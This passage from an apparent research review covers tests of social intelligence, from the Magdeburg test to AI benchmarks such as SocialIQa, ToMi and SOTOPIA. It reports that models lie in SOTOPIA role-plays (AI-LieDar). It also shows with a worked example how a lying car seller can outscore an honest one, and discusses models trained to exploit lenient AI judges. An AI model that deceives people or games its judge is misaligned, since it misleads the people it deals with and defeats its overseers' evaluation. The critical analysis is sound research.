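*New Findings About Social Intelligence* (Conzelmann, Weis and Süß, 2013) suggests that social intelligence has been hard to establish because the concept was ambiguous and there were too few sound tests with nonverbal material. Their remedy was the Magdeburg Test of Social Intelligence. *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct* (Weis, 2008) describes the test's development and reports the results of two studies that used it. The test covers understanding, memory and perception, but not creativity or knowledge. It measures each of the three with tasks based on written language, spoken language, pictures and videos, in line with Campbell and Fiske's advice to vary the method.

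Thorndike had wanted tests of social intelligence to use real people, and the Magdeburg group's test came closer to this than most. Friends and relatives of the researchers let them record parts of their lives with cameras and voice recorders. The understanding tasks consist of eight scenarios, each about one of these people. In an invented example, test-takers read Anna's email to her sister, listen to her on the phone, and rate from 1 to 7 how annoyed she was during the call. Anna has already rated herself on the same question. If she answered 6, a test-taker who answers 5 scores higher than one who answers 2.

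This method, called target scoring, requires neither an expert on Anna nor a vote. Weis also scored the tasks by group consensus, and the two sets of scores correlated between .31 and .78. At the low end they shared only about 10 percent of their variance, so many people who did well under one answer key would not have done well under the other. But Anna's own answers may also be unreliable, because she may have forgotten how she felt, be unwilling to admit to jealousy, or rate a feeling 6 that someone else would rate 4. *Social Understanding*, from the Chair for Methods and Psychological Assessment at the University of Wuppertal, where researchers now work on tests of this kind, says that finding and justifying the correct answer remains a major challenge.

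Weis tested 126 students in the first study and a more varied group of 182 adults in the second. The academic measures came from the Berlin Intelligence Structure Test.

| Correlation between factors | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Social understanding and social memory | .35 | .20 |
| Social understanding and academic reasoning | .00 | .14 |
| Social memory and academic memory | .42 | .67 |

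The data supported a model in which social understanding and social memory were separate factors and perception was not a factor. The second study also did not support a general social intelligence above the two. Among the adults, social memory shared 45 percent of its variance with ordinary memory and only 4 percent with social understanding, so it looks a lot like ordinary memory applied to people. Some of it may still be specifically social, because the same two factors appeared after Weis statistically removed whatever the tasks shared with the academic test.

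Social understanding did much better, since it was almost unrelated to reasoning, as researchers had hoped since the George Washington test, and its scales were fairly reliable (.75 to .85 in the second study). But as with Stricker's test, it is unclear what the scores measure, because the tasks did not agree with an established measure of sensitivity to nonverbal cues. Weis and Süß cite a similar result from 1998, when Davies, Stankov and Roberts found a correlation of −.09 between a video test of social perception and a test of reading emotions in faces.

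Scores on the understanding tasks may therefore reflect something other than the ability to read people. A test-taker who resembles Anna could do well by imagining their own reaction, and Weis examined the effect of this similarity. *The Cue is the Key* (2015) raises another possibility, that people rely on background information instead of social cues. If they know that Anna just lost her job, they can guess that she is upset without listening to her voice. That would be sensible in real life, but a psychologist measuring how well people read voices would have to hide the news about the job.

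### Definitions from 1920 to 2005

The table compares the main definitions by what they count as part of social intelligence. Only three of them clearly include a moral quality.

| Definition | Understanding | Acting | Knowledge | Moral quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike (1920) | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear: "wisely" |
| Moss and Hunt (1927) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Vernon (1933) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
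| Guilford (from 1958) | Yes | Mainly thinking of ways to act | No | No |
| Marlowe (1986) | Yes | Yes | No | Prosocial attitudes |
| Cantor and Kihlstrom (1987) | As know-how | As know-how | Yes | No |
| Greenspan (1989) | Yes | Yes | No | Moral judgment |
| Ordinary people, in Kosmitzki and John (1993) | Yes | Yes | Social rules | Warmth |
| Silvera and colleagues (2001) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
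| Weis and Süß (2005) | Yes | Only as an outcome | Yes | No |

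## Social intelligence as answering questions about people

The Magdeburg researchers asked test-takers about Anna's feelings and compared their answers with Anna's own. NLP researchers similarly give language models short stories and ask about the people in them, but most of these people are invented, so nobody can ask them how they felt. The main early example is SocialIQa, a set of multiple-choice questions that Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) presented in *SocialIQA* as a resource for teaching and measuring social and emotional intelligence in machines. They wanted to know whether a model can reason about what other people think and will probably do. In practice, a model does well if it picks the answers that most people would pick. SocialIQa resembles the George Washington test in this respect, but has far more questions.

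### From a spilled meal to a test question

SocialIQa started from ATOMIC, a database of 24,000 short everyday events with their likely causes and effects. An entry about one person paying for another might record that the payer is generous and that the other person will want to see the payer again.

One of the events was "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor." A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, turned it into "Alex spilled food all over the floor." Another worker received this sentence and a question about what Alex would want to do next. The second worker added some detail (Alex had just prepared the food, and it made a huge mess), then wrote two right answers, including "mop up," and two wrong ones.

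Wrong answers are hard to write because people who invent them tend to fall into habits, such as using negations, that a model can learn to spot without understanding the story. The researchers therefore showed other workers the same story with a different question, about what Alex needed to do beforehand. Their replies, "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat," were reasonable answers to that question but wrong for the original one. Answers collected this way were closer in emotional tone to the right answers than the deliberately wrong ones were.

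The researchers then combined one right answer with two of the four wrong ones. In the published question, the options are for Alex to taste the food, mop up or run around in the mess. Both wrong options look like the deliberately written kind, and few adults would have to think before choosing the right one.

Three workers answered each question, and five more checked the questions reserved for development and testing. The researchers treated the majority answer as correct and discarded questions without a majority. They also removed some of the easier development and test questions, using a program that looked for differences in style.

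The finished set had 37,588 questions, 33,410 of them for training models. About half ask what someone will want to do next or how someone will feel. New workers agreed with the answer key on 84 percent of sampled test questions and 87 percent of sampled development questions. After training, the best model, BERT-large, scored 64.5 percent on the test questions, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

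A majority vote works well for the question about spilled food, but less well when people could reasonably react in different ways. One question is about what people who bullied Sasha all her life will want to do after she gets revenge. The options are to get even, to flee from Sasha, or to do whatever she says. The answer surely depends on what Sasha did and what the bullies are like, which the story leaves out. Some of the answers that people got "wrong" are probably disagreements of this sort. A model that scored 95 percent might therefore be better than people at predicting votes without being any better at understanding the people in the stories.

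The answer options also contained clues to the correct answer. When the researchers hid both the story and the question, BERT-large chose correctly 45.5 percent of the time. It scored 66.0 percent on the same questions with everything visible, so the answer options alone accounted for more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

### GPT-3 and the limits of static text

Three years later, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, asked whether large language models had picked up social intelligence without special training. They gave SocialIQa to three sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, with up to 35 solved examples to learn from. The largest scored 55 percent. It did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main character than about anyone else. In one story, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children for the summer. GPT-3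 predicted that Tracy would want to save up for a vacation, which fits Aubrey better. The right answer was that Tracy would want to let Aubrey know they were appreciated.

The second test, ToMi, is based on the false-belief task that psychologists use with children. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who says "in the box" has not separated what Sally knows from what the child knows. A computer program generates the ToMi stories. In one, Nathan leaves the garden while a banana is in a basket, and Noah then moves it to a suitcase. GPT-3 was right 90 to 100 percent of the time about where objects were. On questions about where people thought they were, it was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing between the two possible answers.

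Sap and colleagues thought the training data might be to blame. Much of it is what they call static text, such as news articles and books written for a general audience. Writers leave out what everyone knows, so this text seldom mentions that people clean up spilled food. It also doesn't show which words a writer decided against. If someone asks where Taylor lives and hears "Somewhere in the U.S.," they will infer that the speaker doesn't know or would rather not say, because a more precise answer was possible. The text doesn't record how readers reacted either, so a model learns from clear and baffling explanations in the same way. And most texts follow one protagonist at a time, which may be why GPT-3 had trouble with Tracy.

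They concluded that making models larger was probably not the best way to give them social intelligence, and suggested using more socially detailed text or learning through interaction instead. But a model that Lourie and colleagues trained on SocialIQa's questions had already scored 83 percent in 2021, almost as high as people, and it had also learned from text. Perhaps a few tens of thousands of short social stories supply much of what ordinary text leaves out. Or perhaps the training taught the model how SocialIQa's crowdworkers tend to think, which would help it much less to understand other people.

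### Scores since 2022

Later models did much better on SocialIQa without that special training. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 400 of the questions, and *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models.

| Model | Reported | SocialIQa score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, trained on SocialIQa | 2019 | 64.5% |
| Lourie and colleagues' model, trained on SocialIQa | 2021 | 83% |
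| GPT-3 | 2022 | 55% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 2026 | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 2026 | 80.6% |
| People | 2019 | 84–87% |

The samples and instructions differ, so small gaps in scores mean little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, scores would probably level off slightly below the human score if people disagree on many of the remaining questions. Such disagreement might also explain why GPT-4 dropped from 79 to 72 percent when Shapira and colleagues asked it to reason step by step before answering, since thinking hard about a question like the one on Sasha's bullies may lead away from the majority answer.

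The classic false-belief tests are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate good models from better ones. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1 answered every Sally-Anne question correctly, including those about what one character thinks another believes. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found GPT-5 nearly perfect, with no "curse of knowledge," the tendency to let one's own knowledge affect one's judgment of what others believe.

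Models still have room to improve on harder question formats. *ZenGen* (2026) reports a test of social understanding on which 20 models averaged 94.47 percent on single-choice questions. Yet the best overall score, by Claude Opus 4.8, was only 72.08 percent, and models differed most when they had to write an analysis in their own words. This matters for the user with the angry partner, who won't give the chatbot three possible meanings of "Fine. Do what you want." to choose from.

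Another test, FANToM, uses conversations in which some characters miss part of what others say. To get credit, a model must correctly answer every question in a set about a conversation. In results published in 2025, which de Haan and colleagues reprint, the best model did this only 44.4 percent of the time.

### The transparent bag

A model can also score highly by recognizing a familiar kind of story. In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models performed as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief tasks. In one of his stories, a bag is full of popcorn but is labeled "chocolate." Sam reads the label but cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate.

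In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) then changed the task so that the bag was made of transparent plastic. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95 percent probability as what she believed was inside. It made the same mistake in versions where Sam could not read, and even where she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

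Ullman argues that a failure like this should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right but cannot do 213 × 261 at all, it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply, and its average score of 99 percent would not show this.

Shapira and colleagues tested such changes on a larger scale. Their title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from his owner. GPT-4 scored 97.5 percent on Kosinski's original stories about moved objects. It scored 0 percent both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on top of them, where anyone entering the room could see it, instead of inside. An older GPT-3 model scored 66.7 and 71.4 percent on these two versions, respectively. GPT-4 had apparently become so good at recognizing the usual story that it gave the usual answer even when that answer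 no longer applied.

A child who passes one theory-of-mind test can often pass others, so a short test is some evidence of the child's general ability. Shapira and colleagues warn that this may not be true of models, whose training data may also have included the published tests.

### How newer models handle altered stories

De Haan and colleagues wrote new altered stories, in case recent models had been trained on Ullman's. In one, a see-through shoe box labeled "nike shoes" contains toys. Claude got full marks on five of the seven kinds of alteration when it could reason before answering, and GPT-5 and R1 made only a few mistakes on those five. Claude did worse with its reasoning mode off. For instance, it answered that a man who had just put toys in a box and labeled it "nike shoes" would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself.

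Every model except GPT-5 failed both of the other alterations, and GPT-5 got half marks on one of them. GPT-4 had failed the same two. In the first, the moved object is in a transparent container, and in the second, it is on top of a container. In the second, for example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude described this as a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

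De Haan and colleagues suggest that a model would have to picture the room to tell the difference. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes the similar point that a model which learns only from language has never seen a transparent bag. But most of the models got the story about the see-through shoe box right, perhaps because it says outright that you can see what is inside.

The flower story is also less clear than Ullman's version, in which the returning character looks around the room. De Haan and colleagues left that detail out. Adu may well think the flower is on the chest until he looks, so Claude's answer is defensible.

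The benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reprint are better evidence of the old habit. On a reworded version of ToMi, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100 percent of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36 percent of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5 percent on false beliefs and 80.5 percent on true ones. A model that always answered as if the character were mistaken would get every false-belief question right without tracking what any character believes.

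Newer models correctly handle most of the changes that made GPT-3.5 fail, so Ullman's examples no longer fairly represent what the best systems can do. De Haan and colleagues think earlier models already had much of the ability, but that odd wording easily led them to wrong answers. That is plausible, but a person who understood beliefs well would not usually do worse when a character's belief is true than when it is false.

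### Social-IQ, the video version

Social-IQ, a benchmark from 2019, uses videos, so a model has to detect cues, such as an angry tone of voice, that a written story could simply state. According to *Towards Social AI* (2024), the benchmark's multiple-choice questions cover the causes of a situation, how and why people act as they do, their mental states and attitudes, and memory of what happened.

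Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) found in *DeSIQ* that a moderately strong language model could learn to score perfectly on Social-IQ from the answer options alone, without the video or the question. A perfect score is therefore not evidence that a model can interpret facial expressions. *DeSIQ* alters the data to make a harder version with much less bias.

*SocialReasonBench* (2026), a newer video test, scores several kinds of social reasoning separately. GPT-4o, by then an old model, scored 85.14 percent on recognizing intentions but 50.00 percent on questions about what would have happened if events had gone differently. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern, while people scored about 85 to 93 percent on every kind of question. The weakness on hypothetical questions matters because anyone choosing between two replies has to imagine how the other person would take each one.

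### Knowing the answer and acting on it

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can answer questions about beliefs can also use that understanding. In the standard Sally-Anne task, the model watches Sally acquire a false belief. In this version, the model had to give her one by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. Each task also had a question-and-answer version with the same structure. The percentages below come from the paper's counts for 440 tasks involving false beliefs.

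| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Someone choosing a model by its answers would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst of the four at acting, over GPT-5, the best. GPT-5 was also the only model to beat the human participants, but its success depended more than theirs on the setting, such as whether the same task took place in a hotel or at a wedding reception. Across five settings, its success rate typically varied by nearly 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for people.

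Newer models are also much better at acting in more lifelike situations. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests models in everyday encounters between people and robots, and scores reasoning and execution separately. In one part of the test, GPT-4o scored 61.3 percent for reasoning but succeeded in only 27.3 percent of episodes. Over the whole test, GPT-4o succeeded in 24.3 percent of episodes and Claude Opus 5.5 in 80.3 percent.

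A definition based on answering questions captures inference about other people, which is a real part of social intelligence. A chatbot that confuses what Aubrey wants with what Tracy wants will give bad advice to both. But SocialIQa makes even this inference easy, because a neutral narrator supplies the facts. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel give their own side and leave things out. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) tests models on one-sided accounts like these and finds that even the best have substantial room for improvement.

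Tests of social intelligence mostly leave out how a system acts toward people. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports the objection that most benchmarks measure "literal" theory of mind, using people's beliefs to predict what they will do, and neglect "functional" theory of mind, adapting to the person the system is dealing with. Research on systems that interpret sound and video has a similar imbalance. Of the 176 papers covered by *The Social Gaze of LLMs*, all dealt with perceiving social behavior and 95 percent with reasoning about it, but only 41.8 percent with interaction.

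SocialIQa is also a static benchmark, so a model's answers don't affect the questions that follow. The user with the angry partner may come back an hour later to say that the chatbot's suggested reply made things worse. SocialIQa doesn't test whether a model can apologize or try again with a person it has upset, because the next question is about somebody else.

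## Social intelligence as reaching goals in conversation

A conversation can test what SocialIQa leaves out, because each reply changes what the other person says next. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a test built on this idea. Two players, each an AI model or a person, act out characters who want something from each other, and a judge scores how well each player did. Social intelligence here means achieving one's goals with other people while balancing them against things like friendship, money and social rules. The test partly meets Thorndike's demand that test-takers have someone to respond to.

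### From a scenario to seven scores

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 40 characters, each with an occupation, a personality, values and a secret, and 90 scenarios, which they checked and corrected. In one scenario, someone is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, but neither can see the other's goal. Family members, friends and romantic partners can see everything in each other's profiles except the secrets, while strangers see nothing. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

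The players take turns, entirely in text. On each turn a player can speak, make a gesture such as a smile, do something physical such as putting on music, stay silent, or leave. The conversation ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns. A judge then reads it and scores each character, much as Ford and Tisak's judges rated students in interviews.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|
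| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship, or its reputation, got better or worse |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide |
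| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms, moral rules or laws |

The overall score is the plain average of the seven, so it can range from −30/7 (about −4.3) to 40/7 (about 5.7). Keeping secrets and following rules earn no points, because Zhou and colleagues expect both as a minimum.

### A lie that raises the average

Suppose a seller wants at least $5,000 for a used car with a slipping gearbox. An honest seller admits the fault and accepts $4,200. A dishonest one says that a mechanic replaced the gearbox last year, and gets $5,200. A judge might score the two sellers as follows (the numbers are invented).

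| Dimension | Honest seller | Lying seller |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 5 | 10 |
| Believability | 9 | 9 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 |
| Relationship | 2 | 1 |
| Financial and material benefits | 1 | 4 |
| Secret | −3 | 0 |
| Social rules | 0 | −7 |
| Average | 17/7 = 2.43 | 20/7 = 2.86 |

The lie lowers the seller's score by seven points on social rules and one on relationship, but raises the other scores by a total of eleven. Even the worst possible score for social rules, −10, would only lower the liar's average to the honest seller's. The liar comes out ahead partly because the price counts twice, once as the goal and once as a financial benefit, and partly because this judge treats the gearbox as a secret and penalizes the honest seller for revealing it. Without that penalty, the two sellers would tie. The relationship score hardly drops because the buyer won't find out until the gearbox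 fails, long after the conversation. Readers who look only at the average will miss the −7 for social rules.

Something similar happened on a small scale in the original study. People playing against GPT-4 on difficult tasks averaged −0.60 on social rules, lower than GPT-4's 0, but their average across all seven scores was slightly higher, at 2.68 compared with 2.59.

Models lie in these conversations too. *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used SOTOPIA to give six models a motive to hide something. In one scenario, the model represents a health department and has to win support for a flu shot that it knows doesn't work. Every model was fully truthful less than half the time. Telling the models to put honesty first reduced the lying but did not end it, and it lowered goal achievement by 15 percent. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But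 honesty still conflicts with reaching the goal in any test that rewards a sale and gives the seller something to hide.

### The first results

In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 7.62 out of 10 for goal completion, ahead of GPT-3.5 (6.45), Meta's Llama-2 (5.38) and the smaller MPT (4.10). Llama-2 had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several static benchmarks, but in conversation it often fell out of character or failed to answer the other player.

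A bad partner also lowered the other player's score, so a model's score in a conversation partly reflects how its partner behaved. In one task, two characters had to discover which friend they had in common. GPT-4 asked Llama-2 about its friends and pointed out that Llama-2 had not answered, but still could not identify the mutual friend. Both models failed the task, although only Llama-2 had been uncooperative.

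The researchers also had people play the 20 hardest tasks. When people played against GPT-4, they scored 5.95 for goal completion and GPT-4 scored 4.85. People bargained better. When GPT-4's goal was to buy a phone for $454, it sometimes opened by offering $454, so further bargaining could only raise the price. A human buyer opened at $400. People also used 16.8 words per turn, compared with 45.5 for GPT-4, which routinely repeated what the other player had said and then answered.

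Some of the human advantage depends on how success is defined. When two players had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people held out for their own choice. Holding out gets a higher goal score, but compromising may well be wiser on a six-hour drive with a friend.

### How well AI judges agree with people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could replace them. The table gives the correlations between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores.

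| Dimension | When models played | When people played |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | .71 | .78 |
| Financial and material benefits | .62 | .34 |
| Relationship | .56 | .49 |
| Believability | .45 | .27 |
| Social rules | .33 | .42 |
| Knowledge | .33 | .19 |
| Secret | .22 | Not reported |

GPT-4's ratings of models shared about 50 percent of their variance with human ratings on goal completion, but only 11 percent on social rules and 5 percent on secrets. GPT-4 was also often more lenient than people on the last two. Such an AI judge would reliably detect that the car seller got a good price but might miss the lie or penalize it too little.

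The low correlations may partly reflect how rarely anyone broke a social rule. When nearly every conversation scores 0, a few disagreements can greatly lower the correlation. *Sentipolis* (2026), a study of simulated characters with emotions, found substantial overall agreement between AI and human judges. But its sample contained almost no violations of social rules, so it could not show whether the judges would agree about them. Either way, there is still no good evidence that the AI judge catches misconduct.

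Newer AI judges do better on some questions than on others. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with human raters most closely on empathy and respectful tone, which depend largely on how a reply sounds. In *SocialGym* (2026), He, Zhou and Sap had models play each other in 22 games, such as Werewolf and Prisoner's Dilemma, whose rules determined the winner. An AI judge using SOTOPIA's criteria agreed with the results in 92.5 percent of comparisons between players. But a game has a winner, so judging it is easier than judging whether someone handled a friend's bad news well.

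AI judges still differ substantially from people on less clear-cut questions, so in *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid trained annotators to compare two models' replies to the same social situation. The annotators could prefer either reply, call both good or call both poor.

### Training models on the scores

A judge's leniency matters more once researchers use its scores to train models, because a model can raise its score either by getting better with people or by learning what the judge scores highly. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to imitate first conversations between copies of GPT-4 and then its own conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. On hard tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 for goal completion, close to the 5.89 it gave itself. Human judges gave the two models 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 therefore scored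 the trained model 1.42 points higher than the human judges did, but itself only 0.64 points higher.

Even so, human judges scored the trained model higher than the original on believability, relationships and social rules, although the researchers had selected the training conversations only by goal completion.

A single score for a whole conversation is also little help in identifying which remarks helped. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and give every remark a share of the credit, from 0 to 1. The reward for a remark is this share multiplied by the conversation's score, so a remark with a share of 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 gets a reward of 4. They calculated these rewards for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, put them on a common scale, and averaged them. A small model trained this way scored 7.17 on hard tasks,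 compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o.

They also compared GPT-4o's scores with human ones, using a different conversation partner.

| Training method | GPT-4o's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Rewards for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the model had not merely learned to exploit the scoring, because the gains held up with five AI judges and five partners, and people ranked the three methods in the same order. The human ranking does support this conclusion, but adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the score by 0.60 according to GPT-4o and by only 0.09 according to people, so most of the improvement in GPT-4o's scores did not appear in the human ratings. Using five AI judges doesn't rule out that the model exploited the scoring, since they may all favor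 the same things.

The three rewards also omit social rules and secrets. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. Under their rewards, the car seller's lie would earn credit because it would not damage the relationship before the conversation ended.

Researchers have continued to train models on SOTOPIA in 2026, but their scores are hard to compare because the judges, conversation partners and tasks differ. A higher score may reflect a more lenient judge or a more agreeable partner rather than a better model. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) uses GPT-5 as the judge and scores all seven dimensions. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) uses DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge and a small Qwen model as the partner, and also measures how much text the model produces. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with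 Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) still uses GPT-4o as the partner in its main experiments. The set of "hard" tasks has also changed, from 20 tasks in the original study to 14 scenarios in later ones, each played by several pairs of characters.

### SocialEval: reaching the goal and showing the skill

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SOCIALEVAL*, object that a final goal score doesn't show how a model reached the goal. A job applicant, for example, may be hired because of tact or because there were no other applicants. The benchmark therefore tests separately whether a model reaches a goal and whether it can recognize the interpersonal abilities involved.

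Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories. In one, the main character tries to escape bullying and can, for example, confront someone or go to a teacher. At each turning point, the model chooses between about two ready-made lines, and its choice leads to the next episode. On average, a story has between nine and ten possible routes, and only 1.4 of them end in success. The second part has 2,493 multiple-choice questions about which line shows a particular ability, covering 32 abilities such as persuasion.

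The stories also differ in whose interests the goal serves. Prosocial stories involve cooperation, negotiation, helping or self-sacrifice, proself stories involve competition, and antisocial stories involve harming other people's interests. The table compares the average person with DeepSeek-R1, the model that reached the most goals. Each cell gives the percentage for Chinese, then for English.

| Task | People | DeepSeek-R1 |
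|---|---|---|
| Reaching prosocial goals | 64.9 / 59.9 | 54.3 / 52.8 |
| Reaching proself goals | 55.0 / 40.0 | 32.2 / 30.8 |
| Reaching antisocial goals | 51.3 / 50.0 | 28.0 / 26.4 |
| Reaching goals, all stories | 61.8 / 55.2 | 47.1 / 45.7 |
| Recognizing abilities | 80.2 / 79.1 | 77.6 / 75.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 was within four percentage points of people at recognizing abilities but trailed them at reaching goals by about 15 points in Chinese and 9 in English. As in Slater and colleagues' false-belief tasks, knowing the answer did not guarantee success. The human figures are rough because they come from 20 graduate students who each played only 14 stories per language.

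Much of the gap comes from stories in which the goal is selfish or harmful. Models preferred friendly, positive lines even when these failed, while people adapted to the character they were playing. Chen and colleagues use Thorndike's definition, which requires acting wisely, yet their scoring counts a failure to harm someone as a lack of social intelligence. A company would probably want its customer service chatbot to prefer friendly lines, but the same preference would be a weakness in a negotiation. It becomes sycophancy when it leads a model to agree with people even when this is bad for them.

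The screenwriters wrote the stories in Chinese, GPT-4o translated them into English, and professional translators checked the results. The English version therefore tests how well a model handles Chinese stories in English, which limits what a comparison of the two versions can show about culture. Both people and models reached fewer goals in the English version, but this could be due to the translation, the language or unfamiliar customs.

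SocialEval is also less interactive than SOTOPIA. The model's choices change the story, but it can only choose from prewritten lines, and the other characters' replies are prewritten too. When Chen and colleagues asked models to write the next line themselves, the result resembled one of the options 67 percent of the time in Chinese and 60 percent in English, so the options often left out what a model would have said.

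### What interaction adds

Whether a set of questions can replace conversation for ranking models seems to depend on the kind of interaction. Across the ten models in SocialGym, success in hidden-role games, where players must work out who is secretly on the other side, correlated .90 and .87 with scores on two theory-of-mind question sets. For simple strategic games such as Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlations were .38 and .47. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but the questions seem to measure the ability to detect a liar better than the ability to decide how far to cooperate.

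Games can also reveal lapses that a single question could miss. In the game Chameleon, all the players except one know a secret word, and they give clues to show that they know it without revealing it to the odd one out. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word itself as a clue. But when the players had to justify themselves while discussing whom to accuse, GPT-5-mini named the word in 70 percent of games and GPT-4o in 96 percent. In one game, a GPT-5-mini player explained that "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout" all pointed to rugby.

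Human annotators in Social Arena commented mostly on what models did, rather than on how well the models understood others. Six of the ten most common themes in their comments were about behavior, such as calming a conflict or repairing a relationship, and most comments on these themes were negative. But each model wrote only one reply, so the annotators could judge the first step of a repair but not whether the repair worked.

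### Polite partners, assigned goals and short relationships

The other player in these tests is usually another model, and models tend to be more polite than real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in tests of AI assistants. Simulated users said things like "please", "thank you" or "sorry" in 39.2 percent of their turns, and real users in 19.9 percent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 real people, in which many simulators were so polite and forgiving that they created an "easy mode". Both studies concern practical tasks, but politeness is probably an even bigger problem in a test of social skill, because a model that has practiced only with forgiving partners has had little practice with someone who writes "Fine. Do what you want."

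In SOTOPIA, the researchers also set each character's goal, which stays the same throughout the conversation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people's goals keep changing in real life. The user with the angry partner may start out wanting permission for the weekend away and realize halfway through that the quarrel is about something else. A judge scoring the original goal would still reward a chatbot that talked the partner into agreeing. The chatbot in that situation is also advising one side, which it would not learn to do by playing one of the characters.

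SOTOPIA also simulates only a short part of a relationship. A couple may have been together for ten years according to their profiles, but they interact for only 20 turns, and neither faces any later consequences. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) tests characters over many consecutive episodes. With a simple memory of earlier episodes, models became worse at reaching their goals as the series went on, whereas people continued to do well. Using many episodes is a better test of whether a model can use what it has learned about someone, although the models were still talking to other models.

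Evidence from real people is scarce. The original SOTOPIA study included 40 conversations between people and GPT-4 and 20 between two people, all role-play. The ChatGPT trial described earlier followed real users for much longer, but it examined outcomes such as emotional dependence, not how skillfully ChatGPT dealt with the users.

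## Attempts at a complete definition for AI

SocialIQa tests whether a model can answer questions about people, and SOTOPIA tests whether it can reach its goals when interacting with them. Li and colleagues wanted one definition that covers both. They write that AI research "lacks a precise yet holistic definition" of social intelligence, because some researchers define it only as understanding others and some only as interacting with them. For this they cite Silvera and colleagues' 2001 paper on the Tromsø questionnaire, which is about people, not AI. Thorndike and Vernon had combined understanding with behavior long before that paper. But the criticism does fit NLP, where most datasets test one narrow skill, such as spotting sarcasm.

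### Three kinds of social intelligence

Li and colleagues divide social intelligence into three parts.

| Part | What it covers | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Using verbal and nonverbal cues to work out people's intents, beliefs and emotions | Hunt (1928) on cues; Barnes and Sternberg (1989) on mental states |
| Situational | Being aware of the social event, norms, culture and speaker, and of how these affect the other two parts | Mostly research on NLP and online communication |
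| Behavioral | Communicating and acting to reach social goals, by sharing information, influencing people or maintaining relationships | Ford and Tisak (1983) on goals; Moss and Hunt (1927) and Vernon (1933) on relationships |

When someone's partner writes "Fine. Do what you want.", cognitive intelligence means realizing that the partner is hurt. Situational intelligence means taking into account that the couple has argued about money all week, and behavioral intelligence means finding a reply that gets the partner talking.

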